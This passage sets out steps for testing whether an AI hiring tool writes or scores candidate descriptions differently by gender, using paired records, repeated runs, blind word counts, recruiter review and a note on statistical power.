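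3. **Repeat.** Submit each version five times in random order, with the prompt and settings that the company really uses. Start a new conversation each time. Privacy International found that the same platform gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts, so a single run could easily mistake noise for bias.
4. **Count.** Decide in advance which words are communal, agentic and analytical, and count the three separately. Count invented duties as well. Whoever does the coding shouldn't know the candidate's gender, which means hiding names and pronouns first.
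5. **Compare within pairs.** Average the five runs, subtract the man's result from the woman's for each record, and look at the differences by type of job as well as overall.
6. **Score the texts.** If another model does the screening, give it the woman's text and the man's text under both gender labels. This separates the effect of the wording from the effect of the label.
7. **Read the pairs.** Ask two or three recruiters to read the descriptions side by side, still without names, and say whom they would interview. Then have them underline every claim that the record doesn't support.

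With 40 records, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.44 standard deviations, measured across the pairs. It will miss many smaller differences, and the results for each type of job will be less precise. A company that finds no difference should add records before calling the tool fair, and repeat the whole test whenever the supplier changes the model.

A recruiter with an engineer's record in hand can check in a minute whether "trains new colleagues" comes from the record or the model made it up. A count can't distinguish the two, so this reading is needed even though it is the slowest step and employers will be tempted to skip it.
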